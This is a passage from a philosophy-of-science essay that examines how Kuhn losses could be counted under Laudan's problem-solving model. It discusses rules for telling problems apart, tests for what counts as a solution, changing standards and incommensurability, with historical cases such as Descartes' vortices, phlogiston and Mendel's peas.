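The result in the example with five gains and three losses depends heavily on these criteria. Suppose that someone who prefers the old theory divides each of the three lost problems in two. There are now six losses against five gains, although nobody has made a new observation or changed either theory. With seven shared problems and one point off for each anomaly, the new theory scores 12 − 6 = 6 and the old one 13 − 5 = 8, so the new theory goes from four points ahead to two points behind.

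People can divide problems differently in good faith. The planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. A Cartesian could reasonably count these as two facts and claim credit for explaining both with a single whirlpool, while a Newtonian could just as reasonably count them as one fact, the orderly arrangement of the planets.

The example generalises, though the argument that follows is not Laudan's. Let a counter replace any problem by as many parts as he likes, provided that exactly the theories that solved the whole solve each part. If the new theory has at least one gain and one loss, its opponents can divide the losses until they outnumber the gains, and its supporters can divide the gains until they outnumber the losses. Either theory can come out ahead. If there are no losses, its opponents have nothing to divide. However finely anyone cuts the list, *g* is at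 least 1 and *l* is still 0. Leaving conceptual problems aside, then, a theory's lead survives every redivision only if it solves everything that its rival solves and something more. Writing O for the set of problems the old theory solves and N for the set the new theory solves, the new theory's lead is safe only if

O ⊂ N.

This is cumulative retention, the condition Laudan wanted to do without. It is also very nearly the restriction he criticised Popper for. Using finite lists of problems doesn't remove it unless there is also a rule for dividing problems.

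In practice people don't divide problems without limit, and some leads are much harder to overturn than others. With five gains and three losses, a critic can reverse the result by cutting each loss in two. With fifty gains and three losses, the critic would have to cut each loss into seventeen parts while leaving every gain whole, which would be hard to defend. The ratio of gains to losses, *g*/*l*, measures how much more finely a critic must divide the losses than the gains to reverse the result, and it seems worth reporting with any count. Weighting the problems doesn't remove the difficulty, since cutting a problem in two has the same effect as doubling its weight.

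### Rules for telling problems apart

One possible rule is to take the problems as the scientists involved listed them. This at least prevents a later counter from adjusting the list to suit the result. Shan gives two such lists from the early study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that cells throw off tiny particles, or gemmules, which pass from parent to offspring. He wanted to explain five things:

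- why a character of a remote ancestor suddenly reappears;
- how the effects of using or not using a limb pass to the child;
- why the male element sometimes affects the mother as well as the ovule;
- how an amputated limb can regrow from exactly the line of the cut;
- how the various modes of reproduction are connected.

Shan reads Gregor Mendel's 1865 paper as posing two problems. The first is to find how many forms the offspring of hybrids take, classify them with certainty and work out their numerical proportions. The second is to find the law by which each pair of contrasting traits in peas changes over the generations.

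If we credit each man with answering only his own questions, Darwin leads by five to two. But Mendel's first problem contains three tasks, and his second covers the seven pairs of traits he studied. If we count these separately, Mendel leads by ten to five. Scientists list the questions that their own theory is meant to answer, in as much detail as their work requires, so we have no reason to expect the items on two such lists to be the same size.

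Scientists also keep redefining their problems while they solve them, which makes the problems hard to count. Shan argues that Laudan took problems too much as given, and that researchers refine a rough question and break it into more specific ones. After 1900, one of the Mendelians' main questions was whether Mendel's principles held universally. They investigated it species by species, and Shan lists twenty plants in which their crosses showed the expected ratios. These results could count as one solution or twenty. If we use the lists of problems that scientists had at the end of a period, an active field will tend to be credited with solving more problems than a neglected one, partly because its members have spent more time dividing its problems.

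Textbook headings look more neutral, since an author has to divide a whole subject for students. But Kuhn warned that textbooks written after a revolution conceal what was lost in it. Midwinter and Janssen test this claim on two books by Van Vleck, who later supervised Kuhn's doctorate in physics. Van Vleck's 1926 survey of the old quantum theory doesn't mention the trouble with *C*, although he had discussed Pauli's paper as a student in 1921. He does point out the loss in dispersion theory, which Kramers had by then recovered with the methods Van Vleck recommends in the book. By 1932 the new quantum mechanics had recovered 1/3, and Van Vleck's book of that year has a whole chapter on the old theory's failures with *C* and related quantities. He didn't mention that no clear measurement had exposed these failures at the time. In his unfinished revision of the book, he cut the chapter to four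 typewritten pages.

Midwinter and Janssen conclude that Kuhn overstated his case, because these books do show some losses. The pattern is still a problem for anyone counting losses, because Van Vleck showed the losses that his own approach had repaired. A count based on his headings would find no loss in *C* in 1926 and a large one in 1932. It would be safer to take the old theory's solutions from textbooks written before the revolution and the new theory's from textbooks written after it, though the theory with the longer book may then appear to solve more problems because that book has more headings. Headings may also leave out applied problems. Elliott (2019), in *Research Problems*, observes that classical accounts often define research problems in relation to theories, while scientists have long pursued applied problems as well. A book arranged by theory is likely to have the same gap.

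A more principled rule would count two problems as separate only if a theory could solve one without solving the other. It would count the 900 positions of Mars as one problem, because a theory that gives the planet's path gives them all. It would also prevent someone from inflating a list by restating one success in several ways.

But whether problems are independent depends on the theory. In Descartes' theory, one whirlpool sets the direction of all six known planets, so their directions are one problem. With only Newton's laws, each planet's direction is a separate starting condition, so there are six. The rule can also penalise a theory for unifying earlier results, which scientists greatly admire. Before Newton, Galileo's account of falling bodies and Kepler's account of the planets were independent solutions to different problems. Newton derived close approximations to both from the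 same laws. If we use Newton's theory to judge independence, these two solved problems count as one, so the score falls.

The philosopher Michael Friedman saw this kind of reduction as central to explanation. He argued that science explains by bringing diverse phenomena under a simple set of laws, so that we have fewer independent things to accept. The idea is attractive but hard to state exactly. In *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, Gemes (1994) grants that Philip Kitcher found telling counter-examples to Friedman's formal version, and offers a repair that relies on a special notion of content. Anyone who counts only independent problems must also define independence precisely, which remains difficult.

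Another approach identifies a problem by the conditions, or constraints, that an acceptable solution must meet. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles asks how far constraints determine what a problem is, using the attempts between 1859 and 1900 to explain the radiation from a perfectly absorbing body. But rival theorists often impose different constraints. Van Vleck expected a quantum calculation of *C* to approach the classical value at high temperatures, while Pauli was content with one that did not. If a different constraint makes a different problem, Van Vleck and Pauli were working on different problems, and anyone counting strictly would find few shared problems in any revolution.

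Independence still seems the most useful of these rules, provided that we apply it in two separate counts. In the first, two problems are separate if either theory needs separate assumptions to solve them. In the second, they are separate only if both theories need separate assumptions. The directions of the planets count as six problems in the first count and one in the second. If the same theory leads in both counts, how finely we divide the problems probably doesn't matter much. But if a change of theory brings five gains and three losses in one count, and five gains and six losses in the other, we can't rank the theories by counting.

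## Deciding whether a problem has been solved

Science can lose a solution only if it once had one, so the number of Kuhn losses depends on what counts as a solution. A lenient test, such as Laudan's, credits the old theory with many solutions, so more can be lost when a new theory replaces it. Laudan's critics wanted a stricter test. If a theory had to be true to solve a problem, there would be almost no losses to count.

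### Deducing the fact

Laudan's test lets a theory draw on initial conditions, particular facts about the case such as where the planets are today, when it entails the puzzling fact. As Moser reports the test, an approximate description is enough. Write *T* for the theory, *C* for the initial conditions and *p* for the puzzling fact. Then *T* solves the problem if

*T* and *C* together entail *p*′,

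where *p*′ is close enough to *p*. The theory need not be well supported, let alone true.

How accurate a solution must be depends on the question. Newton argued that a spinning earth must bulge at the equator. He treated the earth as a uniform fluid and calculated that its polar diameter is shorter than its equatorial diameter by about one part in 230. The modern figure is one part in 298. Laudan counts the problem as solved, which is reasonable if the problem was to explain why the earth is flattened, but less reasonable if it was to calculate how much.

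The initial conditions cause more trouble. Newton's laws, together with the positions and velocities of the planets today, entail that the planets will all be going round the same way next year. Taken literally, the test therefore implies that Newton solved the problem Descartes solved, and one of Laudan's own examples of a Kuhn loss disappears. Laudan's 1977 book required the theory to function "significantly" in the deduction, perhaps to exclude cases like this. But Newton's laws meet that requirement, because the deduction needs them to show that the planets won't turn back. The fault lies in the initial conditions, which already include the fact that needs explaining. Anyone counting losses needs a rule that *C* must not include *p*, or the same fact at another date.

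### Recognising a familiar kind of solution

Kuhn doubted that scientists rely on a definition of this sort. They learn what a solution looks like from exemplars, the standard solved problems in textbooks and laboratories. Physics students often understand a chapter but can't do the exercises until they see that a new exercise resembles one they have already done.

Kuhn thought that research works in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many tiny pendulums joined together. If the joints came apart in mid-swing, the common centre of gravity of the pieces would rise exactly as far as it had fallen. Daniel Bernoulli applied the same idea to water leaving a hole in a tank, imagining that each particle of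 the jet afterwards moved upwards as far as its speed would take it. For a small hole at depth *h* below the surface, the result is a speed of

*v* = √(2*gh*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of 1.25 metres, this is about 5 metres a second.

All of this work used one law, "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn thought these words would have meant very little to someone who had never seen the problems. *Similarity Judgments and Exemplars* (2023) stresses that, for Kuhn, people recognise the likeness between problems before they apply any rule. If so, scientists can't give an outsider a full list of criteria for a solution.

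Bernoulli's result also passes Laudan's test, and within normal science his test and Kuhn's may rarely disagree. But likeness to an exemplar is a poor test for comparing theories across a revolution, because scientists trained on the new theory's exemplars may not recognise the old theory's solutions. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) takes a view somewhere between Laudan's and Kuhn's, in which a problem comes with criteria for an acceptable solution and scientists use them to judge explanations within their current theoretical framework. Rival frameworks may still have different criteria, but someone counting solved problems can at least write the criteria down before scoring either theory.

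### Pink snow, almanacs and a madhouse

Koertge thought that Laudan's test counted far too many theories as solutions. She asked whether the theory "All snow is pink" solves the problem of what colour snow is. It doesn't, because the fact to be explained is that snow is white, and the theory doesn't entail that. A better counterexample would be the theory that snow is made of sugar. Sugar is white, so this theory entails that snow is white and passes the test, even though tasting snow would refute it.

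Laudan could accept this. He treated all deductive solutions as equally good, but not all theories. He would call Einstein's account of free fall a better solution than Newton's, but only in the sense that Einstein's theory has the better overall record. The sugar theory has a poor record, since it can't explain why snow melts into plain water.

Koertge's almanac is harder to dismiss. It lists the dates of the full moon and so entails every one of them. The philosopher Hugh Mellor remarks in *Some Problems about Solving Problems* (1981) that cooks and Zen masters solve problems too. An almanac certainly solves some for sailors, but it needs a separate entry for each date, while a theory of the moon's motion gives all the dates from a few assumptions. The rule against assuming the puzzling fact should therefore cover the theory as well as the initial conditions. Otherwise, supporters of a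 successor theory could avoid every Kuhn loss by adding each lost fact to the theory as another assumption.

Koertge also imagined two inmates of a madhouse who have read Laudan. One asks why he is Napoleon, and his friend explains that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. The friend then asks why this Napoleon has no white horse, and is told that everyone hates the greatest person and torments him by withholding one. Koertge asked whether the two had made progress, given that both explanations are roughly deductive and meet the madhouse's standard that an explanation should please the inmates.

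Laudan replied that standards can change without all being equally good, and that scientists should judge theories by the best methodology available at the time. He had devoted much of a chapter to criteria for choosing a methodology, and his answer is fair if they work. He also claimed that the entailment test has none of the "anything goes" consequences that Koertge feared. This seems wrong, because the deductions are valid and his definition of a problem requires only that someone believe the supposed fact.

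Comparing the inmates' theories with rival theories does more to rule them out. The theory that the man is deluded in thinking he is Napoleon explains his belief, the missing horse and the locked doors, so it would easily score higher. But if the man recovered, he would no longer have an explanation of why Napoleon had no horse, and this would be a Kuhn loss on a mechanical count.

### Whether a solution has to be true

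Koertge wanted to distinguish solutions from adequate solutions. On her account, a theory provides a solution if it meets the philosopher Carl Hempel's formal requirements for an explanation. The solution is adequate if it also passes a test that depends on what people know at the time. Laudan objected that, because he judges theories by the problems they solve, it would be circular to require knowing that a solution is good, or the best, before crediting a theory with it.

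The objection works if a good solution must come from the best theory, but Koertge's requirement needn't mean that. We can taste snow without first deciding which theory of snow is best. Someone counting solved problems could therefore refuse credit for an explanation when independent evidence already contradicts its assumptions. Ptolemy's account of why planets seem to travel backwards would then count as a solution until 1610, when Galileo saw phases of Venus that Ptolemy's arrangement does not allow.

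Requiring a theory to be true would change the count much more. Two theories that contradict each other can't both be true, so they could never both have solved the same problem, and scientists could suffer a Kuhn loss only by giving up a true theory. Laudan objected that scientists grant that Ptolemy explained the planets' backward motion, that Newton explained the shape of the earth, and that the geologist Charles Lyell had a mechanism for changes of climate, although they regard all three theories as false. He thought no working scientist would dispute this. That is too strong, since some would say that Ptolemy only described the backward motion. But Laudan seems right about Newton, and a test that denied Newton any solutions would be useless for studying the history of physics.

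A compromise would be to credit a false theory with a solution when the part of the theory that produced the solution was true. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) describes a group of views that say some of the claims responsible for abandoned theories' success have survived. Stathis Psillos and Worrall have defended versions. Descartes might qualify, since he explained why the planets orbit in the same direction by one rotating body of matter, and astronomers now explain it by one rotating disc. But Ptolemy might qualify too, because his small circle for Mars reproduces the effect of the earth's own orbit. This test is easy to adjust after the fact, because someone who knows what survived can usually find a part of the old theory that matches it.

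Mellor defended truth in another way, arguing that entailment only passes on a theory's truth, so people who aren't looking for true theories have no reason to care what theories entail. Laudan answered that entailment holds between statements that are either true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. Laudan's reply is correct, and it is enough to make his test well defined.

But it doesn't explain why a deduction is worth having. Suppose Galileo's law entails that a dropped stone will fall about 20 metres in two seconds. Before the drop, this gives us a reason to expect the result only so far as we trust the law. Once we have seen the stone fall, the deduction doesn't make us any surer that it did. Laudan could say that the deduction shows how this fall fits with thousands of others, and that we can value this without thinking the law exactly true, as engineers do with Newton's laws.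 But if nobody thought the law even roughly reliable, it is hard to see why we should give the deduction a point. Mellor seems right that solutions get their value from some connection with truth, though Laudan also seems right that we can identify them without it.

In a review of Laudan's book, Gary Gutting suggested that only someone who aims at truth can object to an inconsistent theory. By the usual rules of logic, such a theory entails every statement, so it solves every problem on Laudan's test. Laudan replied that it would also have as many anomalies as solved problems. But his own comparative definition says that an anomaly is a problem a theory fails to solve, and an inconsistent theory has none. The simplest repair is to give a theory no credit for solving a problem if it also entails that the fact to be explained is false.

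Refusing to credit an inconsistent theory with any solutions may be too severe. Kuhn mentions that Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected normal research to remove it. Meanwhile, physicists got good results from the theory by not deducing everything they could. It would be fairer to credit the deductions they actually made.

### When the standards change

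Laudan also held that the standards for a solution change over time, and his main example was the behaviour of gases. The early kinetic theory treated gas molecules as points that do not attract one another. For a fixed quantity of gas at a constant temperature, it implies that pressure *P* and volume *V* are related by

*PV* = constant.

In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for the molecules' attraction, with a constant *a*, and for their size, with a constant *b*:

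(*P* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = constant.

For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the simpler law is wrong by about half a per cent. But if we compress the gas to a twenty-fifth of its volume, the law gives a pressure more than 10 per cent too high. Laudan thought this case showed that physicists had stopped accepting a kind of solution they once considered adequate.

Koertge replied that experiments had become more precise while the norm stayed the same. Physicists had always preferred theories whose predictions fell within experimental error. She seems to be right about the gas law, but this doesn't make the count any more stable. Let *ε* be the experimental error. By her norm, a theory solves the problem if

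|predicted value − measured value| ≤ *ε*,

and better instruments make *ε* smaller. At ordinary pressure the simpler law passes if the error is 2 per cent and fails if it is a tenth of a per cent. The theory loses a solution although neither the law nor the norm has changed, so a count has to state whose measurements it uses.

In a postscript, Koertge conceded that some basic norms had probably changed, and gave better examples than Laudan's. Galileo showed that an ideal law, which no real experiment obeys exactly, can be supported by results that approach it in the limit. Ptolemy was apparently satisfied if a theory matched any one of a cluster of observations, while Brahe and Kepler began to allow for experimental error. Later scientists came to accept statistical laws as explanations.

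Laudan admitted that his test, which requires a theory to entail the result, doesn't yet handle statistical laws. Mendel crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled ones and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled in the second generation. His theory gives each of those seeds a three-in-four chance of being round, which makes a split close to his count very likely but doesn't entail it. A usable test has to count a problem as solved when the theory makes roughly the observed result highly probable, even if the theory doesn't strictly entail it.

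Koertge suspected that later standards can usually explain why earlier ones worked as well as they did. If so, standards improve, and we have a reason to prefer later ones. The treatment of experimental error fits this view well, but Kuhn's examples do not. Aristotelians said that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers dismissed this as a play on words. They wanted explanations in terms of the size, shape and motion of particles, and many of them held that opium soothes the nerves because its particles are round.

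By the mechanical standard, Newton's gravity was no better an explanation than saying that a stone falls because of its nature, and many people rejected his theory because it didn't explain gravity. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost everyone accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. Einstein later explained gravitational attraction. Kuhn concluded that the standard changed with the paradigm when physicists accepted Newton, without rising or falling.

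The table below shows the same five old solutions scored in three ways. The verdicts by the successor's standards are judgements about what its supporters would have accepted.

| Old solution | Did the successor explain the same fact? | Solved by the standards of the time? | Solved by the successor's standards? | True as now understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: a stone falls because of its nature | Mechanical philosophy: yes, by the pushing of particles | Yes | No, a play on words | No |
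| Ptolemy: planets seem to go backwards because they ride on small circles carried by large ones | Copernicus: yes | Yes | Yes, since Copernicans also used combined circles | No |
| Descartes: the planets share a direction because one vortex carries them | Newton: no | Yes | No, vortices conflict with the paths of comets | No |
| Phlogiston theory: metals are alike because they all contain phlogiston | Lavoisier: no | Yes | No, because Lavoisier's reform did away with such principles | No |
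| Classical optics: anomalous dispersion occurs around the frequencies a material absorbs, because charges in it vibrate at those frequencies | Debye: no | Yes | Yes, because the frequencies still had to be right | No, though the frequencies are right |
| Number of old solutions | | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Number of Kuhn losses | | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Laudan's entailment test gives the same result here as the standards of the time, if we grant phlogiston theorists the premise that a shared ingredient produces shared qualities. The successors' standards remove two of the three losses, which is a reason to distrust a count that uses only those standards. The truth test removes the third loss too, which seems perverse because classical physicists had the right frequencies and Kramers had to recover them. It would also leave out the temporary loss, described by Midwinter and Janssen, of the classical value 1/3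 for the response of gases to electric fields.

Withdrawing credit from the old theory always increases the new theory's lead. A shared problem becomes a gain, or a lost problem becomes one that neither theory solves, and either change adds 1 + *k* points to the lead. In the earlier example with five gains, three losses and *k* = 1, removing two of the losses raises the lead from four points to eight. But the same standards have to apply to the new theory. If two of its gains fail them, the lead goes back to four.

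### Facts that turned out to be false

The fourteenth-century philosopher Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and tried to explain why. As Koertge notes, a problem in Laudan's sense need not concern a real fact, so if Oresme's theory entailed that the diamonds would split, it solved the problem. Modern mineralogy has no solution to this problem, so this counts as a Kuhn loss if the definition is taken literally. Bird uses a thought experiment about a false theory to argue against Laudan's whole account of progress.

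A sensible count would leave out the goat's blood problem. On Laudan's definition, the problem lasts only as long as somebody believes the supposed fact, but it would be odd to count it as a loss for mineralogy until the last believer died. It is better to remove a problem when the evidence at the chosen date shows that the supposed fact is false, not merely when people have lost interest in the question.

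Koertge's example of a neighbour, Melvin Mushrush, suggests what to put in its place. Mushrush thinks little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. Koertge pointed out that the scientific problem is why he sees them. Similarly, we might ask why educated people believed the story about goat's blood, but that is a different problem, and probably one for historians.

An abandoned explanation is therefore a Kuhn loss only if the fact it explained was real, the explanation passed the chosen test, and the new theory has no explanation to replace it. If the fact was real but the explanation fails the test, as the appeal to the stone's nature does by mechanical standards, the old theory never solved the problem. If the new theory solves it, that counts as a gain; otherwise the problem remains unsolved.

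Scientists can also be wrong to reject a fact. Many in the eighteenth century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803. Someone counting in 1790 could reasonably have left out any older explanation of such stones, but would have had to put it back by 1810.

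## Comparing theories that pose different problems

The counts so far have assumed that supporters of both theories agree about which facts need explaining. Kuhn denied this. After a revolution, he argued, scientists may stop asking questions their predecessors thought vital and care a great deal about questions nobody had asked before. Before counting gains or losses, someone has to decide whose list of problems to use, and that decision can determine the result.

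Kuhn took the term "incommensurability", meaning the lack of a common measure, from geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the idea to Euclid. The diagonal of a square is √2 times as long as its side, so no unit of length goes into both a whole number of times. We can still see that the diagonal is longer, and Kuhn likewise insisted that we can compare incommensurable theories. But a tally of solved problems also requires whole numbers of the same unit.

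### Concepts, standards and lists of problems

Rival scientists sometimes use one word for different things. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, which made seven. Copernicus's followers counted the earth but not the sun or moon, which made six. The two groups would give different answers to "How many planets are there?" even if they agreed about every observation. Anyone comparing the theories can avoid this problem by asking where Mars will appear in the sky on a given night, because both groups understood that question the same way.

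Grobler (2023), in *Incommensurability Explained in the Terms of Presuppositions*, discusses a harder case, the word "mass". In Newtonian mechanics, a body's mass depends on the body alone. In special relativity, as Grobler presents it, mass also depends on the frame of reference, roughly the point of view from which someone measures the body's motion. If a body has mass *m*₀ at rest, an observer who sees it moving at speed *v* assigns it the mass

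*m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

An electron's relativistic mass at six-tenths of the speed of light is 1.25 times its mass at rest, so the Newtonian question "What is the mass of this electron?" has no single answer until somebody specifies a frame of reference. Grobler argues that physicists can still compare the two theories, because once they know what Newtonians wrongly assumed about mass, they know how to correct the equations. Many physicists now avoid the difficulty by using "mass" only for the rest mass, *m*₀, which is the same for every observer.

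Scientists who fully understand each other may still have different standards. In the eighteenth century, strict Newtonians accepted only conclusions that generalised from observation. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, describes how Georges-Louis Le Sage, David Hartley and others broke this rule by explaining gravity, magnetism and other effects with unobservable ethers. Le Sage defended the method of hypothesis, which supports a claim about unobservable things by showing that its consequences match observations. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid kept the stricter rule and denied that ether theories could be scientific knowledge. Le Sage and Reid could have described a falling stone in the same words and still disagreed about whether anyone had explained its fall.

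Scientists can also disagree about whether a fact needs explaining. Descartes explained weight by fine matter that whirls round the earth and pushes other bodies down, while Newton's followers came to accept attraction without asking what caused it. A count of the problems lost by 1750 would include the cause of weight if it used the Cartesians' list of problems, but not if it used the Newtonians'.

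### Doppelt's reading of Kuhn

Kuhn's early critics, including Israel Scheffler and Dudley Shapere, thought that his case depended on a claim about language. According to Doppelt, they took him to mean that every scientific term changes its meaning in a revolution, so that rival theories cannot share observations, problems or standards either. They replied that this view is self-defeating because people with no common subject have nothing to disagree about. A physicist who gave up Descartes's theory for Newton's would then be no different from one who left physics for neuroscience.

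Since 1978 Doppelt has defended another reading, in which rival scientists are divided mainly by their problems and standards. They can understand each other and share a good deal of data, and even many problems, but they disagree about which facts an adequate theory has to explain. Before Lavoisier, chemists could explain why metals resemble one another. A nineteenth-century follower of John Dalton's atomic theory could still ask why they do, but did not think less of the theory for not explaining the resemblance. Both sides can give good reasons for their preferences, and equally rational people can weigh those reasons in opposite ways.

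Doppelt calls this position moderate relativism and defended it again in *Incommensurability and the normative foundations of scientific knowledge* (2001). One reply is that all scientists value accuracy, scope and simplicity. Kuhn agreed, but thought that scientists in different traditions apply these values differently. Chemists before and after Lavoisier, for example, both wanted unified explanations, but of different phenomena. A better reply, which Laudan and others developed in the 1980s, is that scientists can have good reasons for changing their standards. Le Sage asked Newtonians to allow a second method alongside generalising from observation, one that could explain effects many of them already wanted to understand. But Reid was not persuaded, so reasons of this kind may fail to settle a dispute at the time.

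If Doppelt's reading is right, we can usually state both sides' problems in words that both would understand, which helps anyone who wants to count them. We still have to decide which of these problems to count, and supporters of the two theories will disagree about that.

In *Productivity of interdisciplinary research as a challenge to Kuhn's account of incommensurability*, Harel (2026) uses evidence about collaboration between disciplines to attack Kuhn more broadly. Harel argues that if scientific traditions were incommensurable, scientists from different disciplines would hardly be able to work together. They would disagree about which problems to solve, misunderstand each other's terms, and need something like a second doctorate to take part. Interdisciplinary research would then produce very little for its cost.

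Research across disciplines is common and fairly productive. Harel cites a study by Larivière and colleagues in which 41.2 per cent of papers published between 2000 and 2012 cited work from at least five subdisciplines. Leahey used three measures of how far researchers worked across disciplines. On one, those who did so published 9.6 per cent fewer papers but received 6.2 per cent more citations. On the other two, they published no fewer papers. Harel also describes an example from Park. Biologists held that marsupials had once flourished in South America, and geologists held that South America, Antarctica and Australia had once been joined. Scientists combined the two theories and inferred that marsupials had reached Australia through Antarctica. A group later found marsupial fossils in Antarctica.

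This is good evidence that scientists can learn enough of each other's concepts to work together, though citing another field is weaker evidence than combining its methods with one's own. We can learn much less from it about Kuhn losses, because the biologists and geologists were not rivals. They agreed on one question without having to agree about everything that biology or geology ought to explain. Harel argues that traditions can be incommensurable without competing, which may be fair to Kuhn, who stressed the effects of scientific training. But a Kuhn loss occurs only when one theory replaces another. Harel also limits the conclusion to contemporary science, and does not claim that Kuhn was wrong about the revolutions he studied.

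### Questions that assume something false

Grünbaum's "Can a Theory Answer More Questions than One of Its Rivals?" (1976) raised a difficulty for measuring theories by the questions they answer, as Popper had proposed doing with yes-or-no questions. As Koertge reports the objection, chemists who accept the oxygen theory cannot answer questions about phlogiston, but can only "obviate" them by rejecting what the questions assume. If someone asks how much phlogiston a pound of iron gives off when it rusts, they will say there is no such substance. Equally, a phlogiston chemist would reject a question about how much oxygen the iron takes up. So neither side can claim to answer all the other's questions and more.

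A question presupposes a statement if every direct answer to the question requires that statement to be true. Grobler's example is "Has Mary quit smoking?", which presupposes that Mary used to smoke, because neither "yes" nor "no" can be true otherwise. If she never smoked, the right response is a corrective answer, one that denies the presupposition. A question with a false presupposition is ill-posed, and scientists may withdraw it.

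Grobler's main historical example is the question of how fast the earth moves through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure this speed and detected no motion. Physicists at first kept the question and explained the result by supposing that the earth drags some of the ether along, or that bodies contract as they move through it. Special relativity made the ether unnecessary, and physicists came to regard the question as ill-posed. Grobler admits that this simplifies the history, since Einstein's 1905 paper did not refer to Michelson and Morley's result.

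A withdrawn question should not count as a loss merely because scientists once had an answer to it. Otherwise, when chemists abandoned phlogiston, they would have suffered one loss for the phlogiston in iron, another for the phlogiston in tin, and so on for every substance that was supposed to contain it. Scientists' knowledge improves when they discover that an answer was wrong because the thing it described does not exist.

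When scientists drop a question because it rests on a disputed assumption, they may also drop a real fact that needs explaining. To check, we should restate the question without the assumption and see whether anything is left to explain. If we take phlogiston out of "How much phlogiston is there in a pound of iron?", no question remains. But we can still ask why metals are alike after removing phlogiston from "How does phlogiston make metals alike?" Phlogiston chemists had an explanation for this and Lavoisier did not, so losing that explanation can count as a Kuhn loss. If there is no ether, we can't measure the earth's speed through it, but it is still a fact that Michelson and Morley's instrument showed no effect of the earth's motion. Relativity explains that fact, which may count as a gain.

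Presuppositions can also be about ordinary observations. In 1596 Kepler proposed an explanation for why there were exactly six planets: the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between the six spheres that carry the planets. Newton's theory does not imply any particular number. If we accept Kepler's explanation as a solution, a count for 1750 should include its loss. William Herschel discovered a seventh planet, Uranus, in 1781, so a count for 1790 should leave out the question, which falsely assumes that there are only six.

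The question of what causes gravity is harder to dismiss. Newtonians in 1750 had no evidence that attraction lacked a cause. They had stopped expecting an explanation. If that were enough to remove a question, supporters of any new theory could get rid of their losses by calling whatever they could no longer explain a basic fact. The question should therefore stay on the list, and Descartes' account of weight should count as a lost solution if it passes our chosen test for solutions.

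Grobler sees Kuhn losses as less serious than Kuhn did. Newton gave up the Cartesian assumption that bodies move only when other bodies push them. This allowed him to propose his law of gravity, but he lost the vortex explanation of why the planets' orbits lie in nearly the same plane. Grobler calls this loss a loan because Newton's theory didn't prevent physicists from finding another explanation, as Laplace and others later did.

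A new theory may merely lack an explanation for something the old theory explained, or its assumptions may rule one out. Supporters of the new theory have more reason to hope for a repair in the first case, but someone counting losses should still count the missing explanation as a loss until someone provides it.

### Laudan's replies

Laudan accepted that scientists cannot fully translate many rival theories into each other's terms or into a common language. In *Progress and Its Problems*, he argued that we can still compare such theories, because rivals share some problems and because we can judge each tradition by its own standards.

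Laudan thought that we can state many problems without using either of the theories we want to compare. We may have to use some theory to state a problem, but it can be a theory that both sides accept. In the seventeenth century, for example, some people thought light was made of particles and others thought it was a wave, but both could agree that a mirror reflects a ray at the angle at which it arrives. They could then compare their explanations of this fact.

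Paul Feyerabend, who began writing about incommensurable theories in the same year as Kuhn, also thought that experiments could help to decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Feyerabend held that "temperature" means something different in the theory that heat is the motion of molecules than in a thermodynamics without molecules. Yet Einstein used the molecular theory to predict the random character of Brownian motion, and observations supported him. Even a physicist who doubted that molecules existed could observe the particles through a microscope.

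Comparing theories on shared problems is therefore a good answer to anyone who says that no comparison is possible, but it is a poor way to count Kuhn losses because it leaves out every fact that only one side thinks needs explaining. Scientists are especially likely to lose the answer to a question once they no longer think it worth asking. The count would still include the lost explanation of the planets' common direction, since Newton agreed that it needed explaining, but a count for 1750 would omit the lost explanation of weight.

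Laudan's other suggestion was to score each tradition by its own standards and then compare the scores. We would ask whether its members had solved the problems they set themselves, what anomalies and conceptual problems they had met, and whether their record was improving. The traditions would not need to share any problems, so in principle Laudan could rank all research traditions in science, even if their claims about the world were completely incommensurable.

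The theories' scores would be in different units. A room at 50 degrees Fahrenheit is colder than one at 20 degrees Celsius, even though its number is higher. Nobody has a general way to convert one theory's score into another's units, as we can with temperatures. Scientists in one tradition may count each planet's orbit as a separate success, while those in another count the solar system once. Le Sage would also have given himself credit for solutions that Reid would have rejected.

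Using percentages doesn't make the counts comparable. Suppose researchers in one tradition solve nine of ten easy problems, while those in another solve sixty of a hundred difficult ones. The first group has solved 90 per cent and the second only 60 per cent, but few people would conclude that the first had achieved more. Growth rates can mislead in a similar way. Going from two solutions to four is a 100 per cent increase, while going from 200 to 300 is only a 50 per cent increase.

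Doppelt thought that Laudan's model risked leading to the kind of relativism it was meant to avoid. Laudan wanted a measure that did not depend on any particular tradition, but he allowed traditions to differ about what the problems are, what solves them and how to count them. In his reply to Koertge, Laudan recommended judging both traditions by the best methodology of the time. This would make their scores more comparable, but it would mean no longer judging each tradition by its own standards. A tradition's own standards are more useful for judging whether it has improved on its past record, provided that its members haven't changed them in the meantime.

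### Whose list to use

Koertge warned that losses can vanish if only the facts that people feel a need to explain count as problems. A loss then stops counting once everyone has adopted the new theory and no one misses the old explanation. She thought that most phlogiston chemists felt no need to explain why metals gain weight when they burn, so the weight gain was not a problem for them. Oxygen chemists were not especially interested in the essence of metals, so they felt no loss when they gave up the old explanation.

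Historians may disagree about which scientists considered something a problem. Doppelt writes that phlogiston chemists made serious attempts to explain the gain in weight and failed, which suggests that at least some of them thought it was a problem. The count depends on whether Koertge or Doppelt is right, because that determines whether the gain in weight, which the new chemistry explained, was on both lists of problems or only one.

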